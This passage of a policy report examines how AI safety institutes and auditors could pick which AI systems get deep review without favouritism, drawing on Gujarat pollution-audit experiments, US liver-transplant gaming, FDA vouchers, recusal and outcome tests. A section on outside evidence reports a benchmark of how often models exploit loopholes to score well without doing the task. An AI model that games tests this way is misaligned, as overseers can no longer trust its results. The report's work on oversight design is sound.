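European law goes further on the entry rule, since the AI Act states the criteria and the compute threshold, and the Commission must publish its list of covered models. The act is less specific about deep review. It sets conditions under which the AI Office may evaluate a model, but no order of priority among the models that meet them, and Annex XIII doesn't weight its seven designation criteria. An official who wanted to spare a company couldn't easily keep its model off the list, but could review it last.

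Britain would gain a good deal if its institute published, some months after each release, which models it had reviewed and roughly how deeply. This small change would reveal nothing about the institute's methods, and developers could do little to exploit the information because the review would already be over.

### When inspectors choose for themselves

Publishing a rule limits favouritism most when the rule leaves officials little to decide. But officials sometimes know things that no rule contains, and a field experiment in India measured what is lost when they no longer make the decision.

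In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group from a sample of 960 factories, and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. The regulator still chose its other inspections as before. If too few inspections had been the main problem, the extra ones should have made the factories much cleaner.

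Factories randomly assigned extra inspections got twice as many as the others but complied only slightly more often. The random visits also found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator had chosen. The researchers then used the experiment to estimate a model of how the regulator chose which factories to visit. They concluded that it concentrated its visits heavily on the factories it expected to be the dirtiest, which might get ten a year, while half of the factories got less than one. Inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

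Random inspections in Gujarat would have lost about two thirds of the achievable value, much more than the nearly one quarter lost by a queue that ignored risk in the four-system example. The difference makes sense if a few factories cause most of the serious pollution. Similarly, a few AI systems may pose most of the serious dangers.

The threefold figure comes from the model rather than directly from the experiment, so it depends on the researchers' assumptions about how factories respond. It also can't show that the inspectors were impartial. A regulator could generally find the dirtiest factories and still go easy on two or three well-connected owners, with hardly any effect on the average. AI evaluators may also have less information than the inspectors did, because the same factory can be observed year after year, while a new AI model has no history.

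The study compares judgement with random selection, so its result is evidence against replacing judgement with a lottery for every review. It is also evidence against a formula so rigid that an expert can't act on a well-founded suspicion. A published list of criteria leaves an evaluator much more discretion than a lottery does, particularly if the evaluator can depart from the list and explain why, in which case it would lose much less.

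### When applicants know the rule

American hospitals have long competed for donated livers under a published priority rule. Livers are scarce, and the national waiting list is supposed to give them to the sickest patients first. Until March 2002, a patient's place depended partly on whether doctors at the transplant centre had chosen to put the patient in intensive care, and the centre gained when its patient moved up.

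Jason Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010) studied a reform that stopped counting intensive care towards a patient's place on the liver waiting list. The use of intensive care for these patients fell, most sharply in areas where several transplant centres competed for the same organs. Snyder found no sign that patients' health had changed at the same time. Some centres had probably been sending patients to intensive care to move them up the list.

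The evidence is indirect, because Snyder inferred the gaming from the drop and couldn't identify which patients had been moved to game the system. But the pattern across areas is hard to explain otherwise, since a change in medical practice should have affected a city with one centre about as much as a city with three.

The reform did not make the rule secret. It replaced the input that hospitals could control with a score based on three blood tests, known as MELD, and published the weights:

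MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm, bilirubin reflects how well the liver clears waste, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine reflects how well the kidneys work. Anyone with a patient's results can repeat the calculation. Doubling the creatinine adds about 6.6 points for any patient at any hospital.

A formula like this can still be abused through whatever input is easiest to falsify. A patient who has had dialysis twice in the past week is scored as having a creatinine level of 4, so a false report of dialysis for someone with a level of 1 adds more than 13 points. In 2012 German authorities began investigating transplant centres over false dialysis reports of this kind, which inflated scores even though the formula was public and the arithmetic correct.

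A hospital always wants its patient higher on the list, but an AI developer may want its system lower. In both cases it makes sense to choose inputs that the applicant can't easily change. In the ranking example, a developer can easily promise a limited release and widen it later, or be slow to set up access. Faking the results of a screening test that the evaluator runs itself would be much harder. An evaluator that relies on inputs that are hard to fake can reasonably publish the weights it gives them. One that relies on developers' promises would be open to manipulation even if it kept its weights secret, because developers can often guess which way a promise counts.

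### When the published criteria are broad

The FDA's national priority vouchers, announced in June 2025, are a recent test of broad criteria. A company with a voucher gets a decision on its drug in about one to two months, instead of the usual ten to twelve or so. Early attention from a safety institute can also be an advantage, but a voucher is far more valuable.

Under the criteria the FDA published, a drug could qualify if it addressed a public health crisis, offered an innovative cure or met a large unmet need, or if its manufacturer moved production to the United States. The agency later added a fifth criterion, making medicines more affordable. It named the first nine drugs in October 2025 and six more on 6 November.

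Three of these fifteen vouchers coincided with price agreements between the companies and the Trump administration. The October group included a fertility drug from EMD Serono, on the day the White House announced a deal with the company on fertility treatment. The November group included weight-loss drugs from Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, on the day both companies agreed to lower their prices. Critics, including Democrats in Congress, questioned whether the FDA had the legal authority to run the scheme and whether vouchers had become a reward for companies that struck deals with the president.

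The agency argues that it had publicly listed affordability beforehand as one of the grounds for awarding vouchers, so it could award them for price agreements without breaking any rules. It also argues that patients benefit from cheaper drugs as well as new ones, and that a voucher speeds up a review without lowering the scientific standard. It said that a committee of senior experts from across the agency would examine each application.

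The five published criteria are so broad that both accounts fit them, and almost any useful drug meets at least one. When the FDA announced the awards, it didn't give weights for the criteria or name the companies it had turned down, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a company with an equally good drug and no price agreement had lost out. Publishing the rejected applications, even without names, would have done more to settle the argument than adding criteria.

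### A rule that everyone can read

Publishing the criteria lets outsiders detect when officials depart from them, if the criteria are precise and outsiders can also see what the officials decided. A compute threshold is precise enough, and the EU's list of covered models lets outsiders see the decisions. The American framework's criterion of "state-of-the-art capabilities" would be too vague even if the White House published the full text.

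Publication also does not fix a rule that someone wrote to suit a particular company, such as a revenue threshold set just above one developer's sales. Officials can apply such a rule faithfully for years, and an audit that checks for departures from it will find none. Publication does give outsiders a chance to object. They could argue about the exemption for open-weight models only because somebody leaked it.

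Biased inputs are even harder to deal with, because a published calculation can make them look credible. If A's maker understates the chance of a serious problem, then even if the team publishes its criteria, weights, scores and reasons, everyone who repeats the calculation will agree that B and D deserve the reviews. To correct the figure, the team needs an estimate from someone who knows the system well enough to judge it and has nothing to gain from the answer.

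## Choosing reviewers and deciders impartially

The person who estimates a system's risk should know the system well and have nothing to gain from the answer, but few people meet both conditions. Most people who can judge an advanced model have worked for a developer, hope to work for one, or need a developer's permission to test anything. An organisation that allocates reviews can instead arrange the work so that no single biased person has much power over the result. Every way of doing this requires extra money or time, or sacrifices some expertise.

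### Separating the estimate from the choice

An official who both estimates risks and chooses systems can decide first and then adjust the estimates to match. The organisation can prevent this by giving the two jobs to different people. The estimators score each system without knowing which others are competing for the same weeks of review, and the official who chooses can't change their scores.

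In the four-system example, A's cut-off of about 0.169 depends on the figures for B and D, so an estimator who sees only A's file can't aim for an estimate just below it.

It also helps to collect several estimates and use the middle one. Suppose two honest experts put A's chance at 0.18 and 0.20, while a third, who hopes to work for A's maker, puts it at 0.10. The average, 0.16, is too low for A to be reviewed, but the median, 0.18, is high enough, and it would stay at 0.18 however low the third expert went.

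Taking the median does not protect against a tie that most of the estimators share. Collecting several estimates also uses a lot of expert time. If three experts each spend two days on each of twenty systems, they use 24 reviewer-weeks, twice what the team in the example has for the reviews themselves. One estimator is probably enough for most systems, with two more for any system near the cut-off.

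### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosure takes little effort, and recusal depends on it, since nobody can exclude a reviewer over an unknown tie. But a disclosed tie can bias a judgement as much as a hidden one. Recusal removes the conflicted person from the decision, which works for known ties to one developer, such as shares or a recent job. It does little about a reviewer who would welcome a job offer from any developer, because that person would have to withdraw from every review.

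CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of a California law that sets recusal rules for AI auditors. An audit firm can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. People working on the audit can't look for a job at the company until they finish. Auditors can't evaluate controls that they designed or ran for the company. A firm must refuse the work if it has an interest, other than ordinary pay for the audit, that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.

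Earlier drafts of the law also barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law dropped this, so an auditor can apply for a job at the company immediately after signing a favourable report. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a waiting period for moves in either direction between auditor and company.

Nobody appears to have measured how many AI reviews recusal would prevent, but when the pool of experts is small, recusal can leave too few to do a review. Suppose an institute has five experts on biological weapons, a review needs three of them, and each has a 30 percent chance of a disqualifying tie to the developer. The institute can staff about 84 percent of its reviews. If counting older ties raises the chance to 50 percent, the institute can staff only half of them. With ten experts, it could staff about 95 percent even if older ties counted.

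The shortage would be worst for reviews of the largest companies' systems, because those companies have the most former employees, whom a strict rule would exclude. If the institute then reviewed a smaller developer's system because it could staff that review, the largest companies would avoid review because of a rule meant to prevent favouritism.

An institute can reduce the expertise it loses to recusals by borrowing experts from another institute. It can also let a conflicted expert supply facts in writing, which someone without the tie can then check, but not score the system or vote on it. A third option is to require full recusal only for the ties most likely to matter. In the FDA votes, for example, sitting only on the sponsor's advisory board was a much stronger warning sign than having ties to several companies.

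### Reviewers whom the developer doesn't choose

Recusal doesn't address the conflict of a reviewer who has no shares in a developer and no past job there but may still want the developer to hire it again. The developer can't choose a lenient reviewer if someone else assigns one, and can't reward leniency if someone else pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested both changes together in Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, working with the regulator whose inspections they also studied.

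Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its wastewater and smoke. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could strike off those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

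The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. For two years, the researchers put a randomly chosen half under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges, which couldn't compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
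- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat visits. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000, with the average unchanged.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare the two groups.

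| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | about 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit (75 to 100 percent of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of dust in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories were within the dust limit, but repeat visits found 59 percent above it. The new system removed about four fifths of the false reports, though some readings still clustered just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

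Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the gap shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

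The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to the regulator's penalties. The regulator usually threatened closure or cut off the power when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but seldom when it was only slightly over. A factory just above the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. Similarly, honest reviews of AI systems wouldn't make developers fix problems if they could ignore the findings without penalty.

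### Why the experiment can't show which part worked

Every factory under the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat visits together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The sample was too small to test each part alone, and the researchers also expected some parts to fail without the others. Without repeat visits, auditors might just keep the higher pay without doing better work. With repeat visits but no random assignment, factories would still choose whom to hire, so auditors would still have a reason to be lenient. Even with random assignment, the old price would not have covered the cost of the measurements.

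The accuracy bonus started a year later than the rest of the new system. Reported pollution at factories under that system fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so other changes that season could have contributed. They also found tentative signs that a recent repeat visit made auditors more accurate at factories under the old system.

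The researchers tentatively estimate that the package cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions. The experiment lasted only two years, and they note that over a longer period auditors might start to collude with the people who check them.

Gujarat's auditors had an easier task than AI reviewers. Two competent teams should get similar results if they measure the same chimney ten days apart, whereas two teams that try to break a model's safeguards may find different weaknesses even if both are honest. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked in the sample, enough to assign them at random. AI has only a handful of specialised evaluators, so for some dangers a random draw might have only two candidates. The experiment also tested who reviewed a factory, not which factories got a review, so it supports independent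 screeners and estimators more directly than it supports any rule for allocating reviews.

### Payment from a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a similar payment system for AI, in which companies would pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. Together, two companies at the top of that range would contribute more than the UK institute's annual budget.

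Reviewers paid from the fund would not have to fear losing a client, since no single client would pay them. They would depend on the fund instead, so whoever controls it could favour a company by choosing its reviewers. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, to recruit the founding companies and provide the first money. That may be the quickest way to start, but a company that can stop contributing still has some of the power it had as a client.

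A compulsory levy would avoid this. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, gets most of its money from a fee that it sets according to each company's market value. A company that dislikes an inspection can't withhold the fee. But the levy pays for the overseer, and listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

### Rotation

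Rotation replaces a reviewer after a set period. This limits both the familiarity that grows over years of cooperation and the income a reviewer can expect from one developer. A second reviewer may also notice what the first one missed. Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotation modeled on the rules for British listed companies.

Rotating auditors does little if the audited company still picks the successor. Gujarat's old system required factories to change auditors after three years, yet auditors still falsely passed 29 percent of readings. A factory that had to change its auditor could hire another lenient one.

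Rotation also wastes what a reviewer has learned. A new team must learn a developer's tools, its secure access arrangements and the quirks of its earlier models, which can take up much of a week-long review. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to put a lot of work into understanding the client, as in financial auditing. In American financial audits, the lead partner must change every five years but the firm can stay. An AI evaluator could likewise replace the person who leads the reviews of a developer's models and keep the rest of the team.

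### Places filled at random

A team can also reserve some of its reviews for systems it picks at random from those it would otherwise skip. This protects against bias in the ranking itself, because an official who lowers a system's score or a developer who calls a release minor cannot be sure that the system will escape review.

Suppose a team can review five of twenty systems. It fills four places by rank and picks the fifth at random from the other sixteen, so each of those has about a 6 percent chance of review. If a developer keeps one risky system out of the ranked places in each of ten rounds, there is a 48 percent chance that the draw picks at least one of them. The list has to include updates and variants that developers consider minor, or developers could avoid the draw by labeling a system as minor.

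Choosing one system at random means giving up a targeted review that would probably have found more. The later Gujarat study estimated that random inspections achieved a third as much as targeted ones. If the same ratio holds for safety reviews, replacing one of five equally valuable targeted reviews with a random one loses roughly 13 percent of the total value. That loss seems acceptable because the random review provides a check on the other four.

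The PCAOB mixes the two methods when it inspects audits. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Within each large firm, its inspectors choose most audits by risk, looking for companies whose accounts are likely to contain serious errors and for areas that are hard to audit. They draw some of the others at random so that the firm can't predict which of its audits they will examine, and the firm has no say in any of the choices.

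The PCAOB warns readers not to treat its findings as typical of all a firm's audits, because inspectors deliberately look for risky ones. An AI institute should give the same warning and report the results of its random reviews separately. It also has to prove that it chose the systems for those reviews at random. It can do this by fixing and numbering the list of systems beforehand, then selecting from it with a number that nobody controls, such as the result of a public lottery.

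### Written reasons and appeals

Officials should write down the reason for each choice when they make it, so that they can't invent a better one after a complaint. The note should name the estimates used, any departure from the ranking, and who withdrew and why. This takes perhaps an hour per system and is probably the least effort of all these procedures. A biased official can still write a convincing reason, but anyone who checks the decision later will have specific claims to test.

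An appeal lets a developer challenge an error before it does damage. California's AB 1405 requires the state to give auditors written notice and a chance to fix or contest a problem before removing them from its registry. The American executive order gives developers no comparable right if officials put their system at the back of the queue. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors in audit findings without unduly influencing the conclusions.

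Appeals take time, and companies with large legal departments are best able to use them. An appeal that lasts ten business days would take up nearly half of a 30-day review period. The organisation can limit appeals to factual errors and undisclosed conflicts of interest, assign them to someone who took no part in the decision, and continue the review while they are heard.

A developer has no reason to appeal if favouritism lets its dangerous system avoid review. Its competitors may complain, but they have interests of their own. Other evaluators therefore need a way to challenge a system's omission from review, much as the EU's scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model it has not designated.

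### Licensed verifiers, insurers and other proposals

Most AI proposals focus more on making reviewers trustworthy than on who should choose them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead writer is Miles Brundage of the auditing research institute AVERI, calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw accreditation. It is less definite about payment, and calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay.

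The proposal's audits would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions, so an auditor could check whether the developer was right to call a release minor. None of OpenAI's embedded assessors has that task. The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they could rule out serious deception only at the highest level. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

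Other proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check developers against its safety goals. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot that allows up to five IVOs, and Virginia is studying the idea. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that a market for verification would attract engineers and auditors and build expertise outside the developers, where little exists now. Freedman runs Fathom, the non-profit that wrote model legislation for this approach.

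The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the IVOs that verify them, which would give IVOs a reason to be lenient. Licensing limits this only if the government notices lenient work and revokes the licence. Gujarat's regulator could also strike off dishonest auditors, but most audits under the old system passed factories with little regard to their emissions.

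The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money, so it has a reason to want an accurate review even though the developer is its customer. It would also have a reason to spend more on reviewing the systems most likely to cause a claim, so this is one of the few proposals that address which systems get deep review as well as whether the review is honest.

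That incentive weakens for the worst disasters. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm, the policy covers $1 billion, and a deep review would halve the chance. The review would save the public an expected $500 million but the insurer only $5 million. The insurer might still pay for a few weeks of testing, but it would have little reason to go further. Koivula and Tlaie also see a role for insurers, but consider it challenging because AI risks can be systemic and global. Freedman and Hadfield think insurers need independent verification first, because they currently have no trusted basis for judging catastrophic risks. If so, insurance would increase the demand for impartial reviewers but not the supply.

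Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety research group Redwood Research, thinks much of this literature, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, confuses two kinds of work. One is generating facts, for example by testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. The other is judging what evidence, much of it supplied by the developer, implies about risk. He sees little reason for the same organisation to do both, because they require very different skills.

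Repeat visits like Gujarat's could catch an evaluator that reports false facts, because another team can repeat a test. They would be much less useful against a slanted judgement, because two honest analysts can read the same evidence differently. Recusal and independent funding matter more against slant, particularly when readers can't check the assessor's conclusion because the facts behind it are private.

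Shlegeris also describes a dilemma in scoring developers that refuse access. If assessors give them a bad score, as the website AI Lab Watch did when Google disclosed little about its security, the developer's staff may dismiss the score as uninformed. If assessors use their best guess instead, a developer with something to hide benefits from staying silent. An institute that ranks systems for review can avoid part of this problem by recording the refusal separately from its estimate of risk.

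### Who picks and pays under the current arrangements

| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common assessment fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | Proposal |
| Mandatory insurance | Probably the insurer | The developer, through its premiums | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed organisations | The developer | Bill in Congress |
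| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Law |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants a review | The developer, at market rates | Law, with state criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | The audited company | Usually the audited company | Law, with registration compulsory from January 2029 |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not stated, though METR relies on donations | Agreements signed in November 2026 |
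| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not stated | Promised in September 2026, with Accenture as a partner |
| White House accord | Each signatory | Each signatory | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

None of the laws in the table takes the choice of reviewer away from the developer. Government institutes are the main exception in practice, because the developer doesn't select them and governments pay their staff. But they usually need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

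The California laws instead regulate the relationship between the verifier and the company it assesses. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a designated verifier can accept market-rate payment from the company, but the payment can't depend on the result. The verifier must be free of the company's control and report each year on changes in its funding that affect its independence. These rules ban paying for a favourable result, but a verifier still has an incentive to please a company that might hire it again.

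SB 813 is also voluntary, as Senator McNerney's office said when the governor signed it. The version that became law on 9 September 2026 doesn't shield certified developers from lawsuits, though the Institute for Law and AI describes the bill as a failed attempt to create that shield. Under the final text, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case. This gives a developer some reason to get an audit, and a reason to choose a verifier whose report will help it in court.

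AB 1405 applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it may not cover many tests of what a model can do. It requires auditors to state what they couldn't assess and where their access fell short. Outsiders could use those statements to tell a thorough audit from a shallow one, but the law requires auditors to give the report only to the company.

The White House accord has the nearest deadline. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control in the one-page document. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA (2026), they agreed on 3 December to have minimum internal standards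 in place by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring their auditors. An auditor hired on time may therefore have to start before the company has settled the standards it will be audited against.

The accord calls the auditor independent, but the company that hires the auditor can also replace it. The board committee might protect a strict auditor from executives who want a more lenient one, provided the committee appoints the auditor itself. But directors owe their loyalty to the company and could also prefer a lenient report.

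The government could add something like Gujarat's repeat visits without changing who hires the auditors. MeriTalk reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the president's Super Intelligence Force, suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance. Officials could repeat a random fifth of each auditor's tests and publish how often the results disagreed. Auditors would then need to protect their reputation for accuracy as well as please their clients. But the repeat tests would need the same scarce experts as the government's own deep reviews, and Gujarat got its results by combining repeat visits with a system in which factories didn't control which auditors they got or how those auditors were paid.

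## Checking a finished allocation for favouritism

An organisation can assign reviewers at random, recuse conflicted staff and record its reasons, and still spare its own products or a friend's from deep review. To find out whether it did, an auditor, board or legislative committee has to examine the decisions, usually a year's worth at a time. How much they can learn depends on what the organisation recorded during the year.

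### The allocation record

The record needs an entry for every system the organisation considered, including those it screened and dropped.

| Record | Details to keep | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Every system considered | Maker, release date, any label such as "minor update" | Whether the list leaves out systems that the company released |
| Scores | Every version, with its date and who gave it | Whether a score changed after someone saw the ranking |
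| Conflicts declared | Ties of each scorer, decider and reviewer, and who withdrew | Whether people with ties scored differently |
| Decisions | Deep review or not, who decided and when | How often each maker's systems got a review |
| Overrides | The original ranking, the change and the reason | Which makers the overrides helped |
| Reviewer-weeks | Time planned, time spent and level of access | Whether some reviews were deep only in name |
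| Findings | Severity, on a scale fixed beforehand, and what the developer changed | Whether reviews of one maker's systems find more problems |
| Later incidents | Incidents for reviewed and passed-over systems alike | Whether a system that escaped review later caused harm |

The auditor should first check that the list of systems is complete by comparing it with release notes, customer bills or the product catalogue, because a system missing from the list won't appear in any later calculation.

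### Forty systems on one platform

Suppose a company runs a platform that offers 40 AI systems, ten of its own and 30 from other developers. It screens all 40 and sends two of its own (20 percent) and 15 of the others (50 percent) to deep review. A deep review delays a launch, so the company gains when its own products are not selected.

If ownership made no difference to the choice, the 17 reviews would include 4.25 of the company's own systems on average. The chance that they would include exactly k is

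P(k) = C(10, k) × C(30, 17 − k) ÷ C(40, 17)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding the results for k = 0, 1 and 2 gives 0.096, so a company that ignored ownership would choose two or fewer of its own about 10 percent of the time. Statisticians call this calculation a one-sided Fisher exact test. It is one-sided because the auditor is looking only for too few reviews of the company's own systems, and has to settle on that direction before seeing the figures.

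Researchers commonly want a figure below 5 percent before they rule out chance, so this gap is only grounds for suspicion. If the company had reviewed one of its own systems and 16 of the others, the figure would have been 1.8 percent. Because a single decision can change the result this much, 5 percent is a poor dividing line between favouritism and fairness. If a second year exactly repeats the first, the figure for both years together is 1.6 percent.

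Even a very small figure would not prove favouritism, because the two groups may differ in risk. Suppose the company reviewed 2 of its own 10 systems and 15 of the 30 from others. If the screening tests put exactly those 17 systems in a high-risk band, risk accounts for the whole gap. Now suppose the band holds 20 systems, because it also includes three of the company's own that were not reviewed, making five of its own in total. If the company had left out three of the 20 at random, all three would have been its own less than 1 percent of the time.

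Sorting systems by risk helps only if the risk scores were assigned honestly. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders turned down borrowers because of where they lived. An analysis that adjusted for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, because lenders discriminated by neighbourhood. If the company's product staff lowered the scores of their own systems, an auditor who adjusts for those scores will also find nothing wrong. It is safer to adjust for results that staff can't easily influence, such as automated tests run identically on all 40 systems. If an AI model assigned the scores, the auditor can also repeat the swapped-name check.

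For systems already on sale, the auditor can compare the company's scores with public ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get past refusals. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, tracks 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often a model exploits loopholes to get a high score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on that benchmark. Neither source measures everything that makes a system dangerous, and a model that refuses reliably may still be very capable of harm. But if a company rates its own model as low-risk and outsiders find it among the worst, the auditor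 should ask the company to explain the difference.

### What the reviews found

An outcome test compares how often reviews find serious problems in two groups of systems. The economist Gary Becker proposed the idea for studying discrimination in lending. As Gaebler and Goel (2024) explain in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, if Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally creditworthy Black applicants.

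A company that favours its own products sends them to deep review only when the signs of danger are obvious, but sends a competitor's on a slight suspicion. Its own reviewed systems should therefore have serious problems more often than the competitors' systems it reviews. Where a review is a benefit, the prediction reverses: an institute that gives a favoured developer early attention will review that developer's systems on weaker signs of danger and find fewer problems in them.

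On the platform, suppose reviewers find serious problems in both of the company's own systems and in five of the other 15. That gap, 100 percent against 33 percent, could still be chance. Seven of the 17 reviewed systems had problems, and if those seven were spread at random, both of the company's systems would be among them about 15 percent of the time. The auditor has only two reviews of the company's own products because the company chose so few, so the outcome test is weakest when a company most often leaves its own products out of review. The test becomes more useful as results accumulate over several years. If, after four years, reviewers had found serious problems in six of the company's eight reviewed systems and in 20 of the 60 others, chance would produce a gap that large about 3 percent of the time.

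The auditor also has to decide what counts as a serious problem. The UK's AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so if any vulnerability counted, both groups would score 100 percent and the test couldn't detect favouritism. The institute also found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart, so effort is a better basis for a severity scale. The organisation should set the scale before the reviews begin, and someone who doesn't know who made each system should apply it.

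*On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) shows that the validity of an outcome test depends on how closely decisions are linked to the outcome being measured. That link is loose when reviewers consider how much harm a problem could do as well as how likely it is. In the four-system ranking example, the open-weight model B ranked above the agent product D mainly because a problem in B could do far more harm, even though D was more likely to have a serious problem. A fair team would therefore find problems less often in systems like B, so the auditor should compare systems that could do similar amounts of harm.

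### When average rates mislead

Average rates can differ even if the organisation applies the same standard to everyone. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine police officers who search any driver with at least a 10 percent chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance, and Black drivers have either 1 percent or 50 percent. Searches find contraband 75 percent of the time for white drivers and 50 percent for Black drivers, which wrongly suggests that officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence. Favouritism affects cases near the cut-off, but the average also includes cases far above it.

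This probably happened in Raleigh, North Carolina. Police there searched Black drivers more often than white drivers (4 percent of stops versus 2 percent) and also found contraband on them more often (16 percent of searches versus 13 percent). The outcome test alone would suggest bias against white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues instead used a statistical model to estimate the cut-offs, which came out at 6 percent for Black drivers and 9 percent for white drivers. That suggests bias against Black drivers. They give reasons to trust the model over the outcome test, but acknowledge that it is hard to be sure. An auditor with 40 systems can't do anything similar, because they fitted the model to 4.5 million traffic stops.

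Gaebler and Goel offer a simpler remedy, which is to infer discrimination only when selection rates and outcomes both indicate it against the same group. They prove that a group faces a higher bar if it is selected less often and its selected members succeed more often, provided that one group's share of cases only rises or only falls as estimated risk rises. They found that this condition approximately holds in data on lending, law school, bail and police searches.

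A company that reviews its own products may well break that condition, because it knows them much better than anyone else's. In this invented version of the platform, the company reviews every system with at least a 20 percent chance of a serious problem, whoever made it.

| | Company's own systems | Other developers' systems |
|---|---|---|
| Rated low | 8 systems at 5% | 15 systems at 10% |
| Rated high | 2 systems at 80% | 15 systems at 30% |
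| Average risk | 20% | 20% |
| Sent to deep review | 2 of 10 | 15 of 30 |
| Expected rate of serious problems among those reviewed | 80% | 30% |

The company reviews its own systems less often than others, and when it does review them, it finds problems more often. Both tests suggest favouritism, but the company uses the same cut-off for every system. It knows enough about its own systems to sort them into fairly safe and clearly dangerous ones, while it remains unsure about everyone else's. An auditor who relied on the two rates would wrongly accuse the company of favouritism.

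### Comparing borderline cases

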